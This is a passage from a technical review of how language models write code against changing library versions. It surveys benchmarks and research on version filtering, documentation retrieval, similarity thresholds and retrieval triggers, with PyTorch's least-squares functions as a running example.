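- **Identification:** name a function from a description and the module it belongs to.
- **Signature recall:** write out a function's full signature from its name and the library version.

Cipollone and colleagues compared stable functions, whose signatures were the same in every version, with evolving ones, which developers had added, removed or changed. These are the average scores for the best model or models from each company:

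| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores on stable functions hardly varied by version. Scores on evolving functions were fairly close to those on stable functions for older versions but fell towards the newest. On PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6. Letting the models reason first raised their scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate.

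Cipollone and colleagues attribute the models' weaker results on the newest versions to how little code for those versions existed by the time of training. A function that is a few months old appears in few programs, even if the model's training data includes its documentation. Training cutoffs can't explain the weaker results of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, because their training data extends past the release of every version tested. The pattern may not hold for every library. In the Qiskit tests by Rasyidi and Faiz, Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the newest version than on the oldest.

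When models chose the wrong function, they usually named a different one from the target version or one that had never existed, and rarely one from another version. Parameters from other versions were more common. In signature recall, they made up about 4% to 14% of the parameters that models wrote, depending on the model and library. In calls, the share was under 3%, probably because a call usually needs only a few of a function's parameters.

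In LibEvoBench's calling task, some prompts included a description of the missing function, which raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number as well made almost no difference. Cipollone and colleagues removed the function's name and signature from the description and cut it to at most 600 characters, so LibEvoBench did not test full documentation. The gain shows that models can identify a function from its purpose. Because the descriptions left out the signature, it does not show that models will give up an old signature when the prompt contains a new one.

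### What makes a model follow the prompt

Question-answering experiments have tested the effect of familiarity most directly, and on more recent models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a false sentence with a different answer in the prompt. In another condition, the model first answered the question unaided and then saw the false sentence. Jeripity Venkata also took 100 of the questions and told the models which source to use. The table shows how often two of the models gave the false answer:

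| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| False sentence after the model had answered, obscure subjects | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| False sentence after the model had answered, popular subjects | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The subject's familiarity made a clear difference only when the model had already given an answer. When the false sentence came first, both models followed it on 98.7% of the questions about popular subjects. The instruction had a far larger effect than familiarity, though it affected the two open models less. When told to use their own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

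These figures partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%, so on many of them the false sentence did not replace a correct answer.

A coding agent that writes torch.lstsq and then retrieves the new page later in the session is like a model that has already answered a question. It may be less likely to switch than an agent that retrieves the page first, but this is a guess based on question answering.

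The evidence on familiarity in code is less direct. When Chen and colleagues planted a wrong function name in example code, it did far less harm to GPT-4o-mini's results on Pandas, a library familiar from its training, than on less common libraries. The model's training was correct in that case, but it would be outdated if a well-known function changed. Familiarity should then do harm, which may be one reason modified functions were so hard in the tests by Ashik and colleagues. However, they didn't compare well-known functions with obscure ones.

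Whether a fact tends to change may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this property of a fact predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Function signatures can change over time. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but mostly used facts that don't change.

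The two conditions that Ashik and colleagues tested differed only in how complete the documentation was. The fuller version added the signature, the usage notes and extra length all at once, so the gain could have come from any of them. Liu and colleagues separated some of these parts in NovelAPIBench. Giving Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only the name of the right function cut the share of tasks in which it chose the wrong one from 83.1% to 41.9%. Adding the parameter descriptions then cut argument errors from 19.4% to 6.6% of tasks.

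Models may also be more likely to follow a document that is internally consistent. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, models ignored the document about 47% of the time. That study had swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still pointed to the original answer. In the other, which used newly written passages that were consistent throughout, models followed the document about 96% of the time. Neither study tested code, but a model might similarly be more likely to disregard a documentation page with a new signature and an old example.

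Pilots by Weng and colleagues suggest that naming the function in the task helps, but Ashik and colleagues named it in every prompt and so couldn't measure the effect. Their adoption rates may therefore be higher than a programmer would get by describing a task without knowing which function it needs.

Further training can make a model better at using documentation. In 6.9% of 348 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the full documentation of the right function but wrote its own version instead of calling it. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on tasks with other functions, this fell to 0.3%, and the pass rate rose from 71% to between 83% and 85%, depending on the method. Without documentation, the fine-tuned models still solved at most 2.3% of the tasks, so they had learned to use the documentation in the prompt rather than the functions themselves.

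### Newer models and coding agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Ashik and colleagues on models released in 2026. The closest results come from software companies testing their own products.

Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses Google's Gemini API. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old software development kits, the libraries that programs use to call Gemini. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed 6.8% of the time. They gave the models a "skill", a set of instructions with current model names, sample code and links to the documentation. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to Google. The older 2.5 models improved much less.

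So a recent model that usually writes outdated code can stop doing so when the prompt contains clear guidance. The test measured something closer to an adoption rate than an executable rate, because it checked which SDK the code used, not whether the code worked. Some of the requests that still failed explicitly asked for Gemini 2.0 models, which may have steered the answer towards older code.

Agents can also rely on their training because they never open the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks that each specified the library version, and it never used the tool. They argue that nothing prompts a model to look up a changed function if its training didn't cover the change.

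In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Jude Gao tested a coding agent on features of Next.js 16, a web framework, that were too new for its training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. When the documentation was available as a skill, the agent didn't open it in 56% of cases, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Telling the agent to use the skill raised the rate to 79%.

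Gao got a 100% pass rate by putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent receives at every turn. The index included the instruction "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", but Gao didn't test the instruction and the index separately. The reported pass rates are all consistent with a suite of only 19 tests, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

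Next.js now adds a similar notice to projects automatically. It begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and warns agents that functions may differ from their training data. It then directs them to documentation inside the installed package, which should match the version the project uses.

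## Filtering by version and keeping the index current

Unlike the documentation inside an installed Next.js package, most stores mix pages and code from many releases, and similarity scores don't distinguish between releases. A version filter removes items that aren't valid for the target version before the retriever ranks the rest. Maintainers can also keep old material out of the store by updating stored code or rebuilding the index when a library or project changes.

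### A version filter step by step

A version filter has four steps:

1. Read the target version from the project's dependency file. In Python this is often requirements.txt, where the line torch==2.6.0 pins PyTorch to version 2.6.0.
2. Label each stored item with the versions for which it is valid. Maintainers can do this once, when they add the item.
3. Remove every item whose label doesn't include the target version.
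4. Rank the remaining items by similarity to the request and put the top-k in the prompt.

If V(d) is the set of versions for which document d is valid, and v is the target version, the retriever from the first section becomes

Retriever({d ∈ D : v ∈ V(d)}, q, k)

When the filter runs first, the retriever ranks the remaining items as before. If the retriever instead picks five items and the filter then removes four, the prompt gets only one example, even if the store holds several more valid ones.

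Suppose the store has one example of each of PyTorch's three least-squares functions, labelled with the versions on which the call runs:

| Stored example | Label | Target 1.8 | Target 1.10 | Target 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.gels(B, A) | before 1.3 | removed | removed | removed |
| torch.lstsq(B, A) | 1.2 to 1.12 | kept | kept | removed |
| torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B) | 1.9 onwards | removed | kept | kept |

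For version 2.6, the filter leaves only the new function, so it no longer matters how closely the old page matches the request. For version 1.8, the filter removes the new function, which didn't exist yet. A rule that always preferred the newest page would wrongly choose the new function for version 1.8.

Version 1.10 is harder because two of the calls run on it, and one of them, torch.lstsq, is deprecated. If the labels record the versions for which PyTorch's developers recommend each call, the range for torch.lstsq ends at 1.8 and the filter removes it. This labeling is better for new code, though someone maintaining an old program may need the page for the deprecated function.

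The filter does nothing about partial matches, such as the page for torch.linalg.solve, which is valid for version 2.6.

### Missing labels and wrong version ranges

Forum answers and code from public projects often have no version label. A filter can drop these unlabelled items, which may be a large part of the store, or keep them and allow outdated code to be retrieved.

Sometimes the project containing the code specifies which library version it uses, and this can serve as a label. For LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues collected code from projects whose requirements.txt pins the library to a specific version. This label identifies one version on which the code was meant to run, but not how long the code stayed valid.

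A language model can also label documents by version. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, indexed 882 document versions twice, once with a program that read the version from file names and headers and once with a language model. Their system answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the program's labels and 86.9% with the model's. But every file had a machine-readable version, and the model received the file path along with the first 2,000 characters. The test therefore shows that a model can find a written version, but it didn't cover text that lacks one, such as a forum answer that doesn't mention its version.

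Version ranges can be wrong if versions are compared as text. "1.10" then comes before "1.9", so a label of "1.9 or later" would exclude PyTorch 1.10 to 1.13. Stuhlmann and colleagues avoid this by converting each version to a number. Release dates can't replace version numbers, because developers often maintain several versions at once. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

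Automatic checks can also miss outdated examples. PyTorch 2.6 still contains a stub named torch.lstsq, so a program that checks whether the name exists would label the old call as valid. Cipollone and colleagues count a function as deprecated once it disappears from the documentation. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it would flag torch.lstsq late, because the function's page stayed in the documentation for a while with a deprecation warning. Running the example is a better check, but it can miss a change in behaviour, like the one to torch.floor_divide in version 1.13.

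Setting the version range too narrow is probably worse than setting it too wide. A narrow range removes current examples, while a wide one lets outdated examples through, and Weng and colleagues found that an outdated example does much less harm when a current one is also in the prompt.

### Too few examples, or no stated version

A strict version filter may leave few relevant examples. The retriever still returns k items, so it replaces the outdated examples with ones that are valid for the target version but only partly match the task.

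The target version can also be unclear, because a dependency file may contain a range, such as torch>=1.9, instead of a single version. One solution is to check which version is installed. If the code has to run on every version in the range, the filter should keep only examples that are valid for all of them. For least squares, torch.linalg.lstsq works for all of torch>=1.9, but no function works for all of torch>=1.8, because the old one stops working at 1.13 and torch.linalg.lstsq doesn't exist in 1.8.

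If there is no dependency file or installed library, a system can ask the user which version they use, assume the newest one, or search without a version filter. VersionRAG searches without a filter when the question doesn't call for a particular version. Assuming the newest version seems reasonable for a new project but risky for an old one.

### How VersionRAG organises versions and changes

Stuhlmann and colleagues give an example of retrieval failing without a version filter. PyTorch 2.1 added a `bias` parameter to `torch.nn.Transformer`. Given a question about the parameter's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary retriever ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages mention the parameter and the 2.0 page doesn't. The version number in the question had too little influence on the embedding to offset this.

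VersionRAG stores documents in a hierarchy. Each category contains documents, each document has versions in a fixed order, and each version contains the pieces of text that the retriever searches. The system also stores change records, which describe what developers added, removed or modified between consecutive versions. It takes some of these records from release notes. For the rest, a program compares the two versions and a language model describes the differences.

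A language model classifies each question and extracts the document and version it refers to. If the question is about one version, the system searches only the text labelled with that version. It answers questions such as "When was this function removed?" from the change records, because often no single page contains the answer. For example, a page for Python 3.13 that mentions an option shows that the option exists in 3.13, but not that it was missing from 3.12.

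The researchers first published VersionRAG in October 2025 and later revised it. The revised version tests it on 869 questions about open-source software, drawn from 313 documentation files and 569 changelogs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Four models answered them, with these results:

| System | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral Small 4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
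| Plain RAG | 44.8% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 57.6% |
| VersionRAG without change records | 82.0% | 87.4% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| VersionRAG | 89.4% | 94.4% | 87.2% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the version hierarchy, which added 21 to 47 percentage points, while the change records added 5 to 8. On a second set of 547 questions about amended British laws, plain RAG answered 21% to 26% correctly and VersionRAG answered 68% to 75%.

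### How much a simple filter achieves

Stuhlmann and colleagues also tested a much simpler system without a hierarchy. It labels each piece of text with a document name and version, extracts both from the question, and searches only the pieces that match. This is essentially the four-step filter, except that the version comes from the question instead of a dependency file.

With GPT-5.4 mini, plain RAG answered 40.5% of the questions correctly, the simple filter 85.5%, and the full VersionRAG system 94.4%. The filter therefore achieved 45 of the 54 points that VersionRAG gained over plain RAG. On the same index, VersionRAG without change records scored 86.1%, and its 0.6-point lead over the filter could easily be chance. The researchers ran the filter with only one of the four models.

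The 45-point difference probably overstates what a filter would do for a coding assistant. Half of the questions are about which versions exist or when something changed, which a programmer who wants a working function call doesn't need to know. Only 143 of the 869 questions are about the content of a particular version. Plain RAG also searched longer pieces of text, so version handling was not the only difference between the two systems.

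Removing the change records changed accuracy on questions about content by at most one point for any model. On questions about changes, it lowered accuracy by 14 points on average when a changelog stated the change and by 28 points when nothing did. So the labels are enough for finding the right documentation for a known version.

Change records could still help to create the labels, since a version range records when something was added and when it was removed. Their usefulness depends partly on how well the system handles gaps in the history. The researchers removed intermediate versions until 26% were left and repeated 107 of the questions about unstated changes. GPT-5.4 mini then named the exact version only 20% of the time, down from 82%, usually because that version was no longer in the store. But in 85% of cases it correctly named the two remaining versions between which the change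 had happened, so the missing releases made its answers less precise but not more often wrong.

### Filtered advice for three Lean releases

Lu and colleagues tested a version filter on shortening Lean proofs, a task closer to code generation. Their store holds 9,237 pieces of advice, each based on one or more pairs of a long proof and a shorter version. They collected the advice under Lean v4.24.0, then labeled it by recompiling the shortened proofs under three older releases, v4.14.0, v4.16.0 and v4.22.0. A piece of advice counts as compatible with a release only if all of its shortened proofs compile under that release.

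This rule is strict because a single failed proof removes the advice for that release, even if the proof failed because of a renamed theorem that has nothing to do with the advice. Advice based on many proofs has more chances to be removed.

They then had two models shorten proofs of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Each model worked without retrieval, with the full store, and with only the advice that was compatible with the target release. They left out advice taken from Mathlib in all cases, since they couldn't recompile it under other releases. The table shows the average reduction in proof length, with the best result for each model and release in bold:

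| Model | Lean release | No retrieval | Full store | Filtered store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | v4.22.0 | 56.0% | 55.4% | **57.4%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | v4.16.0 | 60.6% | 60.4% | **62.2%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | v4.14.0 | 58.5% | **62.9%** | 59.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | v4.22.0 | 27.6% | 27.8% | **30.3%** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | v4.16.0 | 27.1% | 28.4% | **29.0%** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | v4.14.0 | **29.4%** | 29.1% | 27.6% |

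Filtering gave the best result in four of the six cases. Both exceptions were on v4.14.0, the oldest release. Gemini 3 Flash did best there with the full store and second best with filtering. GPT-OSS-20B did best without retrieval and worst with filtering. Lu and colleagues attribute this to v4.14.0 having much less compatible advice. Gemini's result fits that explanation, because some of the removed advice must have been useful. GPT-OSS-20B's result fits less well, since the full store didn't help it either.

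On average across the six cases, filtering beat no retrieval by only 1.1 percentage points and the full store by only 0.3. With 75 problems and no margins of error, chance is hard to rule out.

The system's design may also hide some of the benefit of filtering. The system compiled every attempt and sent errors back to the model for repair, so incompatible advice could waste attempts without leaving broken code in the final proof. Filtering might help more in a system that doesn't check its output.

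### Version-specific problems in GitChameleon 2.0

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests generated code by running it, whereas the Lean test measured length and VersionRAG measured answers to questions. The benchmark has 328 Python problems based on changes in 26 libraries. Each problem states a library version, and the generated code has to pass hidden tests with exactly that version installed.

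One problem asks for the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function in PyTorch 1.9. PyTorch didn't have a function for this until version 1.11, which added torch.special.log_ndtr, so the solution uses a function from SciPy, another library. A version filter would correctly remove the page for torch.special.log_ndtr, but a retriever that searched only PyTorch's documentation would then find no replacement.

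For the retrieval test, the researchers put 536 documents in one store, with one to three relevant documents for each problem. The retriever compared embeddings and returned three documents. These are some of the pass rates:

| Model | Without documentation | With three documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% |
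| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 37.8% |

Misra and colleagues describe the gains as up to about 10%, which matches GPT-4.1's 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 17 points, but its score without documentation was unusually low; it averaged 46.4% over ten runs with some randomness in its output.

With documentation, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 59.4% of the problems. Poor retrieval caused some of the failures. On average, it missed about half of the relevant documents, and more than half of the three documents it returned were irrelevant. Every problem states its library and version, so a filter could have removed many of the wrong documents before ranking. The models must also have caused some failures, because pass rates varied widely between models that received nearly the same documents.

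Retrieving three documents instead of one helped 12 of the 19 models with reported results for both, and hurt six. Arcee CoderL's score fell from 46.3% to 36.6%. The extra documents were more often irrelevant, and some models evidently handled them better than others.

The version that Misra and colleagues published in July 2026 adds scores for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only without documentation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.2%, the highest in that condition and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash with three documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.6%. All of the library versions date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models have had more time to learn them, and the benchmark can't measure how models handle a library that changed recently.

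### Updating stored code before indexing

Maintainers can rewrite outdated examples instead of removing them. Shao, Innan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PennySynth* for PennyLane, a Python library for quantum computing. They built a store of 13,389 examples from official repositories, other public code and material from the QHack programming competition.

One of their examples shows the process. A program first extracted a function from a public file. The function called qml.templates.AngleEmbedding, which newer versions of PennyLane no longer accept. Claude 3.5 Haiku then received the code with instructions to use qml.AngleEmbedding instead, make a similar change to a second call, add missing imports and leave everything else alone. In outline, with the second call left out, the change was:

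```python
# Before
qml.templates.AngleEmbedding(inputs, wires=range(n_qubits))

# After
qml.AngleEmbedding(inputs, wires=range(n_qubits))
```

Next, a program checked that the new version was valid Python, included the necessary imports, returned its results in the same way and performed nearly the same quantum operations as the original. If any check failed, the store kept the original code.

That fallback prevents a bad rewrite from replacing a good example, but it also leaves outdated code in the store. The checks also don't run the code on the current version of PennyLane, so a call to a function that no longer exists could pass because it is still valid Python. In the printed example, the instructions named both replacements. Without such a list, the rewriting model would have to rely on its training data, which may be out of date.

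With the store, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64%, 68% and 52% of the QHack challenges from 2022, 2023 and 2024, with five attempts at each. Without retrieval it solved 36%, 43% and 24%. These gains come from the whole system, which also let the model repair code that failed its tests. Shao and colleagues didn't test the rewriting step separately, for example by comparing the updated store with the original code.

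Shao and colleagues compared sources of examples on the 25 challenges from 2022. With 8,245 examples from unofficial public code, the model solved 40% on the first attempt. Adding 1,934 examples from official repositories raised this to 52%, a gain of only three challenges. They attribute the gain to the official code's consistency with the current version, but the official examples may also have been better in other ways.

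Rewriting didn't remove all the old code. On the 2024 challenges, Shao and colleagues found that retrieved code sometimes introduced old gate names (the names of quantum operations) or incompatible signatures. Misused functions rose from 9% of failures without retrieval to 17% with it, but that is a rise from one failure in 11 to two in 12, and the count of 11 doesn't fit the low pass rate they report for the model without retrieval. The specific cases they describe are better evidence than these percentages.

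### Rebuilding the index when code changes

Stored code can become outdated quickly. Lu and colleagues took 194 proofs that compiled under Lean v4.19.0 and tried them on later releases. Of these, 187 still compiled under v4.22.0, 141 under v4.26.0, and 140 under v4.29.0. More than a quarter had stopped compiling within ten releases, and most of the drop came between v4.22.0 and v4.26.0. This suggests checking the store after each release instead of at fixed intervals.

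For a project's own code, the target version is the current state of the repository. When a file changes, an indexing program can delete the old version's items from the index, split the new version into pieces and embed those. If a programmer renames a function and the program skips the deletion, the old definition stays in the index, and a search may return it instead of the new one. Separate branches complicate this, because a definition that is correct on one branch may be outdated on another.

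Library documentation needs different treatment, because if the newest pages overwrite the old ones, a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8 loses the only documentation that matches it. It is better to add each new version under its own label and filter by the version each project uses.

The work needed to keep an index current depends on what it contains. Stuhlmann and colleagues report that VersionRAG used 5,200 to 5,700 tokens of language model processing for each document version. GraphRAG, which has a language model extract facts and relationships from every piece of text, used 135,000 to 175,000. Consecutive versions of a page are mostly identical, so processing only the differences takes far fewer tokens. But an error in a change record stays in VersionRAG until someone rebuilds that part of the index. In Lu and colleagues' system, supporting a new Lean release requires recompiling the stored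 proofs.

Some systems make the changes themselves searchable. *CODENS* (2026) turns changes to a project's code into documentation, which developers can query through a chatbot.

Another approach is to fetch documentation with each request. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) searches the web for official pages about the libraries a task needs, extracts import statements and short usage examples, and filters out outdated or incompatible references. This avoids keeping an index that can become outdated, but a web search may well return the page for the newest version when the project uses an older one, so a version filter is still necessary.

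### Evidence on outdated calls

Most of these tests don't count outdated calls. VersionRAG measures correct answers, Lean Refactor measures proof length, and GitChameleon 2.0 and PennySynth measure pass rates. Fewer outdated calls could improve any of these results, but so could other factors.

In the signature experiment by Weng and colleagues, the models wrote no old calls when the prompt contained only the current definition. This result is the best guide to what a perfect filter or an up-to-date index could achieve. A real filter would do worse, because it would sometimes choose the wrong definition or find no current one. The old definitions in the experiment were just one commit behind, so even a short delay in updating an index can matter.

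The closest test that used retrieval is in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, which scored programs both with and without deprecated functions counted as correct. The gap between the two scores reflects programs that worked but used a deprecated function. Retrieving documentation for the right version had the smallest gap of the methods compared, at 3.66%. But a method can also have a small gap because few of its programs work, and a method that changed the model itself scored highest when only current functions counted.

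*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found less benefit. Adding retrieved function signatures for a specific version raised the study's compatibility measure by 0.1 to 2 percentage points and the pass rate by at most 1 point, and it slightly lowered the pass rate for some models. The study suggests two reasons. The retriever searched with the task text, which describes a goal instead of naming functions, so it often returned signatures for related functions that the code didn't need. The signatures could also conflict with what the model had learned about another version. A version filter doesn't fix the first problem, which is one of partial matches.

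## Similarity thresholds and deciding when to retrieve

Even after a version filter has removed outdated items, the retriever fills the prompt with k items, however poorly some of them fit. A similarity threshold sets a minimum score, t, and leaves out anything below it. The prompt then receives

{d ∈ Retriever(D, q, k) : sim(q, d) ≥ t}

which may be fewer than k items, or none. If nothing passes, the model has only the request and its trained-in knowledge.

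### One request at three thresholds

Suppose a programmer using PyTorch 2.6 asks for a least-squares fit, and the store has no version labels. The scores in this table are invented:

| Stored item | Score | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.lstsq(B, A), outdated | 0.88 | kept | kept | kept |
| torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B), current | 0.86 | kept | kept | removed |
| torch.linalg.solve(A, B), partial match | 0.71 | kept | removed | removed |
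| Note on which drivers work on a graphics card | 0.63 | kept | removed | removed |
| Code that resizes an image | 0.18 | removed | removed | removed |

A similarity threshold of 0.75 removes the unrelated code and the partial match, but it also removes the note about drivers, which the programmer needs if the data is on an Nvidia card. A threshold of 0.87 leaves only the outdated call. Weng and colleagues saw models write the most outdated calls in this situation.

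No threshold can keep the current call and remove the old one, because the old one scores higher. If their scores were swapped, a threshold of 0.87 would happen to work for this request. But the two texts are so similar that a small change in the programmer's wording could reverse their order again.

### Why a threshold for one system doesn't suit another

A BM25 score has no upper limit, and a longer request tends to produce higher scores because it has more words to match. The score also depends on the other pages in the store. If someone adds a thousand pages that mention "lstsq", the word becomes less rare and contributes less to the score of every page that contains it.

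Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, but different embedding models produce scores in different parts of that range. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, cite earlier work in which typical scores differed by up to 0.3 between models. They therefore set a separate threshold for each of the eight embedding models they tested.

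Chen, Imani and Ahmed (2026) had a more extreme problem in *ProjAgent*, which looks for functions that follow similar steps and represents each step by a vector taken from inside a language model. At first, even unrelated steps had uniformly high cosine similarities because the vectors shared a large common component, so a threshold would have removed very little. The scores became useful only after the researchers subtracted that component.

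### Tests of thresholds on code

Few studies of code generation have varied a similarity threshold and measured the resulting code. An early one came from Microsoft. Drain, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Code with the Help of Retrieved Template Functions*, trained a small model to write Python functions from a signature and a description, with existing functions as templates. In one condition, the model received the best template only if its score was above the median for all requests. They measured the output with BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the original function:

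| Templates in the prompt | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 5.76 |
| The best one, if it scored above the median | 6.98 |
| The best one, always | 7.69 |
| As many as fit | 9.66 |
| As many random ones as fit | 5.52 |

Using the threshold did worse than always including the best template, so even the low-scoring templates helped on average. But BLEU measures how closely the generated code resembles the original, not whether it works, so a wrong line copied from a template can still score well.

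Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *REPOFORMER*, later found that low-scoring code could usually be left out of the prompt without reducing accuracy. They tested StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model, on RepoEval, a benchmark for completing code in existing projects, using three similarity measures. The prompt included the top ten snippets if the best one scored above a threshold, and none otherwise. In most cases, including snippets for only the 60% of tasks with the highest scores matched the accuracy of including them for every task. This saved no retrieval time, because the system had to search before it could compare scores.

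Chen, Imani and Ahmed tested how well a threshold picks out relevant code. They took 9,598 pairs, each consisting of a step in a function to be written and a step in the existing project, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge which pairs followed a similar procedure. A pair passed if the existing step was similar enough to at least two, or in some settings three, steps already accepted as relevant. These are the results with two:

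| Threshold | Pairs kept | Share of kept pairs that were relevant | Share of relevant pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2,036 | 3.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.65 | 997 | 5.4% | 27.1% |
| 0.70 | 410 | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.80 | 45 | 6.7% | 1.5% |

By these figures, there were about 200 relevant pairs in total. The lowest threshold kept about 73 of them. The highest kept only three, and 14 out of every 15 pairs it kept were irrelevant. Chen, Imani and Ahmed chose a threshold of 0.65 and had a language model check the pairs that remained. The scores came from their special vectors, so an ordinary embedding might do better or worse.

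Talukder and colleagues give the clearest examples of unusable code with high similarity scores. They looked for functions that one appliance's control software could reuse from another's. Of 4,815 pairs of functions above their thresholds, only 128 passed automatic checks for matching hardware and structure. They inspected by hand 40 of the rejected pairs that had no hardware-related names in common. Twelve scored at least 0.90 but were incompatible, including a function that reads an analogue input paired with one that switches a light and buzzer, which scored 0.960. The only borderline case, two functions that set up the same kind of display, scored 0.713, so raising the threshold would have removed it before those twelve.

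Two studies outside code generation suggest that the exact threshold may not matter much within a moderate range. *Rehearse* (2026), which retrieves records of earlier attempts for an automated research system, tried thresholds from 0.30 to 0.60. Accuracy was about the same from 0.40 to 0.55 and fell at 0.35, where the system retrieved more loosely related attempts. *ThreatForest* (2026) matches steps of a cyberattack to a catalogue of known techniques. Raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 removed only about 5% of the matches, although a panel had judged only about 29% to be correct. Most of the wrong matches therefore scored at least 0.4.

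None of these tests measured whether a threshold removes outdated code. Weng and colleagues note that studies that retrieve code from a project generally use a single snapshot of it, so an old definition and its replacement would seldom both be candidates for retrieval.

### Documentation for common and rare functions

A threshold applies to what the retriever has found, but a system can also decide whether to use retrieval at all. A 2024 Amazon study by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, showed why this can matter. They built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted a call as valid if its name and arguments fitted the right function's signature, but didn't run the calls on the real services.

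They grouped the functions by how often each appeared in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. Rare functions appeared at most 10 times and common ones more than 100 times. The model first wrote a draft call, and the retriever used the draft to look up one document. To imitate an imperfect retriever, the researchers arranged for that document to be the right one only half the time.

These are the shares of valid calls for GPT-4o:

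| Functions | No documentation | Always one document | Document only when triggered | Tasks that triggered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% | 50.56% |
| In between | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% | 9.33% |
| Common | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% | 3.41% |
| All | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% | |

Always adding a document raised the rate for rare functions but lowered it by 39.02 points for common ones. It brought the rates for all three groups to near 50%, the share of tasks with the right document. GPT-4o seems to have followed whatever document it received, even for calls it could get right without one. The formula for when an example helps, R × (1 − W − a), fits these results well. With W at 50%, it gives a reliance R of 82% to 89% in every group.

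A more accurate retriever would have hurt performance less. In a separate test with StarCoder2-3B, a smaller model, documentation stopped hurting performance on common functions once the retriever found the right document more than 80% of the time. For rare functions, documentation helped even when retrieval was poor.

### Two ways to trigger retrieval

Jain and colleagues tried two triggers, both of which start from the model's draft call.

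The first check looks up the name of the drafted function in an index of all known functions. If the name isn't there, the model has probably invented it, and the system retrieves documentation. With StarCoder2-3B, this check brought the rate for common functions back up from 67.32% to 85.37%, slightly above the 84.39% without documentation. But the rate for rare functions fell from 46.07% to 35.96%, because the check doesn't trigger retrieval when the model names a real function that is wrong for the task or calls the right one with the wrong arguments.

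The second trigger uses the model's confidence. A model writes a name in pieces, called tokens, and assigns each a probability. The confidence in the call is the lowest of these:

confidence = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If the name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.62, the confidence is 0.62. The system retrieves when the confidence is below 0.8. The formula leaves out the arguments because a model may give them low probabilities for harmless reasons, such as when several values are acceptable.

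For the results in the table, either trigger was enough to start retrieval. This raised GPT-4o's overall share of valid calls by 8.20 points compared with no documentation. The other four models tested this way gained between 6.91 and 16.40 points.

The index check and the confidence check could both miss outdated calls. If the index lists only the functions in PyTorch 2.6's documentation, a draft that uses torch.lstsq triggers retrieval, but if the index also covers older versions, the same draft wouldn't. The index check can't detect a function that kept its name but changed its arguments. Confidence may be even less help, since a model trained on many uses of torch.lstsq could generate it with near certainty. Jain and colleagues didn't measure this, because they grouped functions by how common they were rather than by whether they had changed.

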